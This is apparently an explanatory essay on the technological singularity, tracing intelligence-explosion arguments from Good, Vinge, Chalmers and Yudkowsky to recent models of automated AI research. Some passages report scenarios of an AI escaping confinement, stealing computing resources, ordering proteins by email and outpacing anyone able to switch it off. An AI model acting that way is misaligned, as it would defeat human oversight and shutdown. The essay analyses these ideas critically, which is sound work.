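# The Singularity: Sudden Self-Accelerating Machine Intelligence and Why Experts Find It Threatening to Their Own Work

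## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become better than people at designing machines. Those machines design still better ones, the cycle repeats, and machine reasoning soon far surpasses human reasoning. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and in essays by a few mathematicians and computer scientists. The leading AI companies now openly aim to hand AI research over to their own systems, so people plan for the scenario as well as speculate about it.

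The singularity raises the questions of whether and how fast it would happen, and what it would do to people whose work is thinking, such as scientists, programmers, lawyers and translators. Writers have long connected the two. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which popularized the term, expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the event approached, until truly productive work belonged to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

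### One word, several meanings

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did not claim to be the first to use the word. He quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which another mathematician, John von Neumann, spoke of technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The word was already ambiguous before most people had heard it, because von Neumann, Vinge remarks, seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

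Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the ideas about the singularity current at the time into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one that its enthusiasts tend to make. The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so people who judge the future by their own experience will expect too little change. Its stronger claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human minds have produced every technology so far, and that a world shaped by smarter minds would be different in kind from ours. Its stronger claim is that nobody can forecast such a world at all, just as nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well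 as it does.

The intelligence explosion, a term from the statistician I. J. Good, is the idea of a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence improves its own source. The strong claim is that this loop "goes FOOM", in Yudkowsky's phrase, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission triggers more than one other.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people mix these schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable, which the horizon school denies, and that progress will keep its old pace, which the explosion school denies.

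The horizon claim is also weaker than the chess example makes it look. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict who will probably win. Still, some people close to the work share the feeling behind the claim. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that full automation of AI research would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". There are also finer distinctions than Yudkowsky's. For example, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists at least five senses of the term, including a loop in which better technology of any kind speeds up the making of new technology, whether or not anything gets more intelligent.

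From here on, "the singularity" means an intelligence explosion that outruns human foresight and human work. General acceleration is different, and evidence for it does not easily apply to this scenario. Human engineers made the long, smooth progress in computer chips, so that progress is poor evidence about what would happen once machines did the engineering.

### Shapes of growth

Suppose the amount of research that machines can do in a day starts at 1 and keeps doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. How sudden the intelligence explosion would be then depends on how long the later doublings take.

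| The quantity reaches | if every doubling takes 2 years | if doublings take 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ … years | if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | after 2 years | after 2 years | after 2 years |
| 4 | after 4 years | after 3 years | after 3 years |
| 8 | after 6 years | after 3 years 8 months | after 3 years 6 months |
| about 1,000 | after 20 years | after 5 years 10 months | a day and a half before the end of year 4 |
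| about 1 million | after 40 years | after 7 years 2 months | two minutes before the end of year 4 |

A fixed doubling time gives exponential growth, as with compound interest. The percentage gain is the same every year, here about 41%. When the doubling time keeps shrinking, the percentage gain rises each year and the growth is super-exponential. In the middle column of the table, the quantity is still finite on any given date, because the doubling times 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on add up without limit, so only a finite number of doublings can happen before that date.

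In the last column, the doubling times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on never add up to more than 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The quantity becomes infinite at the four-year mark, which is called a finite-time singularity. For most of those four years, the growth hardly looks like one. After three and a half years the quantity is 8, compared with about 7 in the middle column.

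Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that much recent modelling confuses growth that is faster than exponential but always finite with growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. The equation these models usually start from cannot represent the first kind. Suppose a measure of machine intelligence grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow about 300-fold in the first year, compared with roughly threefold at a steady 10% a month. It would never become infinite, although the first few months look like the start of growth that would.

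In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in models of technology. Returns are increasing when doubling what you have more than doubles the speed at which you add to it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff supposed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists, and that machines would one day be able to do a computer scientist's job. Once the machines contributed as much as all human computer scientists, the halving time would fall to two years, and it would keep shrinking as more machines were added.

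His equations reach infinity in 4.6 years if society spends enough each year to buy, at the starting price, a second profession's worth of machines. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, which suggests that the shape of the curve matters much more than the amount spent.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid somewhere before that point. He called infinity "a bit high" and instead estimated that the scientific community would grow to at least 100 times its former size within those 11 years.

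Ord reads such models the same way. A curve may fit very well over a huge range of capabilities and then flatten as it meets some ceiling, such as the limits of chips, training data or intelligence itself. He also cautions that the shape of the curve depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures could even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system runs between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it is bad at other tasks.

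### How fast is "instantaneous"?

Popular accounts often describe the singularity as happening all at once. Taken most literally, that means a finite-time singularity, or infinite growth at a point in time. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects this. He notes that Kurzweil, the person many people most associate with the singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and asked how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The objection that nothing physical grows to infinity is therefore correct, but it does not apply to the serious versions of the claim.

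In a sudden explosion, machine intelligence would go from roughly human to far beyond human in minutes, days or weeks, while remaining finite. Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would be like a month or two after it, "or a day or two". People usually expect such speed because machine thought runs at the pace of transistors, which are faster than neurons, so progress would speed up once machines do the improving.

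A sudden intelligence explosion is often called a "hard takeoff" in this literature. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, it differs from a "soft takeoff" only in how quickly the process reaches its limits. In his book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed matters because it affects what anyone could do in response. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

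The third reading, and the most common among AI researchers today, is milder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Such an acceleration doesn't require an unusual growth curve. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. A student who began a four-year doctorate in such a period would finish it forty years of progress later. This would be slower than a sudden explosion, so people would have time to notice and debate it, but it would still be far faster than anyone trains for a profession.

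### How people build frontier AI

Whether any of this could happen depends on which parts of AI development machines can take over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that produces frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable systems of the day. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them, such as a technique that might improve performance or a guess at why a model behaves oddly. They design experiments to test the ideas, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, sometimes on many machines at once, and watch for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. The successful ideas go into a training run, a long computation in which a neural network adjusts its internal numbers as it processes an enormous body of data. The largest runs can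 take three months or more. Developers then evaluate the new model on batteries of tests and improve it further. Every step from the first experiment onward uses compute, meaning computing hardware and the processing time on it, and developers must divide the same stock among experiments, training and running the finished systems.

Much of this is intellectual work that a good enough machine could do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as already "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading companies. Increasing compute, however, requires factories to make more chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement: better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires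 training a new model, while the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. The argument over speed is therefore mostly about a software-driven explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code while the number of chips stays roughly fixed.

There are three main positions on how fast this would happen. Some people, of whom Yudkowsky is the best known, expect a sudden explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly at electronic speed and far surpass us within weeks or less. Others argue from the automation of AI research that machines doing the researchers' work could compress years of progress into months, if the gains from the extra labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A third group expects gradual progress. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could quickly match the capacity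 of the whole world, and the writer Kevin Kelly thinks slower processes would soon limit what faster thought could achieve.

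## The original argument for a sudden explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959) outlined it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then "clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. Whether this ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

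Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dating it to 1965. It is one paragraph long, and Good had tried out the material in talks in 1962 and 1963.

### Good's paragraph, step by step

Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that outclassed everyone at mathematics and translation but designed poor circuits would not count.

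Good then observes that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so by his definition an ultraintelligent machine must be able to do it well. A critic who doubts that a brilliant machine would have any talent for engineering is in effect questioning whether anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine.

Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He says there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He gives no durations, and only the word "explosion" suggests speed in that passage. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects computer parts to pulse perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, though he thinks an ultraintelligent machine would still have to do a great many things in parallel.

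Good therefore concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine would have to teach people how to control it, not just obey them, and Good does not explain how they could check its advice. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. According to an account of the paper on Gizmodo, most people who quote the paragraph still leave out the condition.

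They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The Gizmodo account connects this claim with the dangers people saw at the time, such as the arms race, war and pollution. Good therefore wanted the machine built soon to save humanity from its other problems, but he made its safety depend on a condition he had no method for meeting.

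B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine, one beyond every genius, "at double the cost". He offered no evidence for this guess about how much intelligence the extra money would buy.

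In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps that Good left implicit. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one is more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each of its successors.

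If more intelligence always means better design, each of these steps follows from the one before, but together they show only that each machine is better than the last. The machines could keep improving forever without passing a modest limit, just as the sequence 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on never reaches 2. The steps also don't imply that the time between one machine and the next gets shorter.

### Machines that build faster machines

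Good also compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but the computer of 1965 was the work of a whole profession. A machine slightly better than any one engineer might still lag behind all of them together. In 1985, Solomonoff addressed this by estimating that at most several thousand people drove computer science forward, then asking what it would take to have ten thousand machines, each as able as one of those people.

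Training a very intelligent machine is expensive, he pointed out, but a second one costs little more than its hardware, because its owner can copy over what the first has learned. He put the price of hardware with the computing power of a human brain at about ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. With the cost halving every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars after forty years.

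From then on the machines matter to the growth of computing itself. Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = R·x

which means that the community grows as fast as money buys new machines, and

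d(ln x)/dt = A·c

which means that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173 so that the human community on its own would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once the community is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so doubling its size makes it grow about four times as fast. A quantity that grows this way reaches infinity in a finite time.

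In his middle case, the curve reaches infinity after about eleven years. The community takes about five years to double and is ten times its original size just before year ten. It reaches a hundred times its original size, roughly as far as Solomonoff trusted the curve, about six weeks before the curve reaches infinity. The constant fall in cost had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his expectation that more would be discovered rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

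In these equations, the machines become cheaper and more numerous, but each stays as able as a human scientist. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that the equations understated the effect. Two scientists can exchange information only slowly, while the parts of one large machine can share everything, so a machine with n times the capacity should produce much more than n times the science. He was more cautious about the machine improving itself. He called that ability a critical point in the development of AI, and reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had also failed to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

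The best-known form of the argument is shorter and comes from Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. It assumes that the AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience it. Two years after machines reach human ability, their speed doubles. They can then do two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings follow the pattern in the last column of the earlier table, which ends in a finite-time singularity after four years. Two years of work takes about 17 hours after ten doublings and a minute after twenty.

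This argument assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, because the easiest improvements were made first. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½, 1⅛ and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added work, so every doubling takes two years and growth is ordinary exponential growth. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and he no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

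### Vinge on speed and control

Solomonoff thought that machines could help people cope with the flood of inventions by explaining each new technology and predicting the results of social action. Vinge expected a less orderly change, and he argued that it would be fast by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that did this even faster would be as far ahead of us as we are of animals. They would also build their successors "on a still-shorter time scale".

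Vinge's famous remark about the blink of an eye is a little more careful than its reputation, because he wrote "perhaps". He also called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Strictly, exponential growth is steady doubling, which can be slow. The suddenness has to come from the shrinking time scale, which Vinge supports with a comparison to evolution but no numbers.

Vinge gives more of an argument about control. He says that Good described the runaway process but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge considers two ways of keeping control and rejects both.

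The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results safely. Vinge compares this to locking someone in a house with jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's time would take the jailers about half a minute, and he argues that over some years of planning the prisoner would surely find a way out. The other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge replies that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He thinks a ban would also fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

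In the prison example, the machine's only advantage is speed, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He doubts that speed is the important part, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He thinks truly superhuman minds would differ from ours in some deeper way. This is a fair objection to any argument based only on faster chips, including the one that ends in four years.

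Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believe, hardware would stop improving long before it matched the brain, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would be a golden age, but also an end of progress. Like Good's, his argument for a runaway depends on automating design, and he leaves open whether that is possible.

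### The premise that Good left out

Chalmers wanted an argument whose critics would have to name the step they rejected. His version has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

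He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain would lack real understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that only behaves like a superhuman scientist would change the world just as much. The evolution argument is the weaker one because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom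 pointed out, human intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck, and we would be here to notice it only where that luck had held. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers therefore relied mostly on the brain simulation argument.

Whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI depends on how people build it. If they use machine learning, they can keep improving the learning algorithm to get more intelligent systems. Other methods do not extend like this. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not give us more intelligent babies. Likewise, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

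The last premise is Good's explosion, and Chalmers makes its hidden assumption explicit. Suppose the first superhuman machine is more intelligent than its creators by some margin, say 10%. If each machine can create one that beats it by at least the same margin, intelligence eventually exceeds any given level. At 10% a round, it reaches more than a hundred times the starting level after 49 rounds. This works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

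He sees three ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, each machine would be better than the one before, but even after infinitely many rounds intelligence would never be more than about 21% above where it started. This sequence could fit everything Good wrote except his conclusion that an explosion would follow.

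Chalmers says the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, one size of step and perhaps a hundred rounds. The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability can be used to improve itself. Programming is one example, because better programmers can write better programming systems. Other abilities would explode with it only to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

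The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules such series out, because it stipulates a minimum gain in every round. That answers the logical point, but the argument then depends on whether the stipulation holds, as he more or less admits. In his reply he calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and says he is mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentators focused on it.

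He defends it with three arguments. Small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in what gets designed. More intelligent systems would also find new methods instead of exhausting a single one. Finally, the space of possible minds is so vast that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. The third argument is the most convincing, but it shows only that intelligence far greater than ours is possible, not that each increase would make the next one equally easy.

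A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a useful test of Good's reasoning. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and the pupils' brains eventually limit how much they can improve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument needs to explain why machines are different. Their greater intelligence doesn't explain it, because the superteacher is also better at the relevant skill.

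### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden explosion

Yudkowsky (2013) answers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a machine could use its gains to improve its own brain. He notes that humanity's advances in agriculture, science and computers have built on one another for thousands of years, but people have never been able to use them to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. He therefore expects a machine's growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

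He turns Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a question about how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it puts its thinking into better algorithms or more computing power. He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates the possible answers with a nuclear pile, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. In a pile, k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1.

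If k were below 1 for an AI, its self-improvement would fizzle out. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose results grow only with the logarithm of its effort, because the number of possibilities to search grows so quickly. Suppose a million units of effort yield 20 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 20 raises the effort to 1,000,020 units, which still yields 20 to four decimal places. Machines as clever as John von Neumann might exist in such a world, but millions of them would achieve little more than one. If k were slightly above 1, progress would accelerate steadily as AIs took over a growing share of the world economy's thinking, and people would have time to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

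The sudden explosion corresponds to k far above 1. He argues from human evolution that returns could be that good. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in real-world ability did not require exponentially more effort. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but he reaches roughly the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

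The evidence counts against the fizzle, since better brains apparently did not become hopelessly hard to find. It bears less on the proportionality thesis, because natural selection did the designing throughout and was no more intelligent when it worked on *Homo erectus* than when it worked on *Australopithecus*. An explosion requires the designer to improve along with the design, and the fossil record contains no case of that.

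In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers. By the time these quick improvements run out, it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures, which was an unsolved problem in 2013. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and the factories to build much faster processors.

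An obstacle would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent looks for a way around whatever is blocking it, whereas a pile of uranium does not try to push the control rod back out. But he warns that each such scenario brings in many extra assumptions, and that nobody yet understands how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. The paper presents the size of the returns on such improvements as an open problem.

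### What would make the explosion sudden

That first pile shows that large returns are not enough for a sudden explosion. When Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. They shut it down after 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings. The reaction was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the pile could not have sustained itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fourteen doublings would then have taken less than a second and a half, with an almost identical return per neutron.

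Growth in intelligence depends on the same two quantities, the gain in each round of improvement and the time a round takes. The first round in the table takes two years and raises intelligence by 10%.

| | every round takes 2 years | each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| every round adds 10% | 100 times the starting level after 98 years | 100 times the starting level within 4 years |
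| gains shrink: 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | levels off about 21% above the start | levels off about 21% above the start, within 4 years |

With proportionality alone, Good's explosion takes a century. Chalmers gives his own conclusion a similar timescale. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks years would not be unreasonable for the later steps. To get a faster explosion, he adds the premise that superhuman machines will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Faster hardware produces the results in the right-hand column only if thinking is what takes up the time. An experiment, a training run or a chip factory does not go faster because the machine waiting for it thinks faster. Ord has shown that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round falls rapidly toward zero.

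Speed alone would still produce something remarkable. Chalmers imagines a being that does as much in one second as the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even without any new kind of insight, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But this is a claim about how capable machines might become, and it doesn't establish how quickly they would get there.

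An explosion can happen in days or weeks only if the early rounds are short too. If each round takes half as long as the last, the whole process never takes more than twice as long as the first round. With a first round of two years, the machine is only a third more intelligent after three and a half years, and almost all the growth comes in the final months. To finish within a week, the first round can take at most three and a half days. An AI that needed a new three-month training run to improve itself could not do that. One that could rewrite its own working software or take over more computers perhaps could, which is why Yudkowsky's scenario begins there. His AI also has to find enough quick improvements to become capable of the slower ones before anyone who can switch it off does so.

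## The argument that automated AI research would compress years into months

The argument that most AI researchers now debate is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's scenario, which needs a machine that can make itself much more intelligent before anyone switches it off. In this argument, a company builds a system that can do everything its researchers do and runs a huge number of copies. The copies propose ideas, run experiments and train new models. When they have trained a better system, copies of it take over the work on the same chips, so no single machine has to rewrite itself.

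Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automated AI research would compress years of progress into months in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They emphasise that this requires no sudden jumps in ability, only the usual kind of software improvements speeding up further improvements. The next month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors turned the idea into a story, *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The most prominent statement of the argument is the September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues.

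### A workforce of copies

Training a frontier system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a system has enough chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that for the systems of early 2025 the number was probably hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

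Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce by division. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, then

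10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

or 20 million. A day's research might take ten times more or fewer tokens, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers.

Even this wide range leaves out some of the uncertainty. It assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity to generate tokens, although the same chips serve its customers. If OpenAI gave a twentieth of that capacity to research, the central estimate would fall to one million.

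The amount of computation needed to run the first such systems could matter even more. Eth and Davidson warn that a system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as the companies already employ. They expect this requirement to fall soon afterwards, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

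They guess that once the workforce is large, the doubling time might shrink from six months to one or two. This first speed-up comes from having more researchers, and it would happen even if better software didn't help the copies work. On its own, it would make progress fast, but progress would then stop accelerating. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

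Better software can reduce the computing power each automated researcher needs, so that the same chips run more copies, or it can make each copy a better researcher. But good ideas get harder to find as people or machines use up the easy ones.

In a toy model by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out even though the workforce keeps doubling.

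If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1½, 1⅛ and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. This is the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find and measured in months instead of years. The doublings get faster only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because a full doubling would exactly cancel the doubling of the workforce.

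Chan and colleagues express the same contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

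(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while doubling the quality of the software divides it by 2^β. As long as people do the research, the amount of labour depends on hiring. Once machines do all of it, the amount of labour depends on the software. Chan and colleagues assume that the two then rise in proportion, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

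(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Now every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows if it is smaller, and stays exponential if they are equal. Fully automated research therefore accelerates without extra chips or people if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

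### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take values for the equation's parameters from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past research effort with software progress in three subfields of AI. Their estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, though the margins of error are wide.

The difference between the exponents is 0.39, and 2^0.39 is about 1.31. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine:

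4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues stop the calculation there, but the series continues. As the number of doublings grows, the 0.76⁹ term shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The same assumptions that make progress ten times faster after 17 months therefore make the software infinitely good two months later. They acknowledge in general terms that such models imply infinite progress in finite time, and that this is impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, but they don't mention that their own example reaches infinite progress at about month 19.

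In the model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. Progress is ten times as fast as today when a tenth of the 19 months remains, a hundred times as fast about six days before the end, and a thousand times as fast about 14 hours before. The first 17 months produce eight and a half doublings, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. Most of the compression comes in the last few weeks, when the equation is least reliable.

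By month 17, the software is about 370 times as good as at the start. Software has improved that much before, but more slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For progress to become a hundred times as fast, however, the software would have to be about 130,000 times as good on the same chips.

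Nobody knows whether efficiency can improve that much. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that a model from the research group Epoch AI has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, while one of Davidson's has a limit of a trillion times. The tenfold speed-up fits under both limits, but the hundredfold one fits only under Davidson's.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of researchers. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, every later doubling would be proportionally shorter, and progress would be ten times as fast in under four months.

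Its value for λ, 1.40, is less cautious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues themselves expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear.

The next table compares the published example with steady growth and with a case where r is 0.8, taking λ = 0.8 and β = 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in all three.

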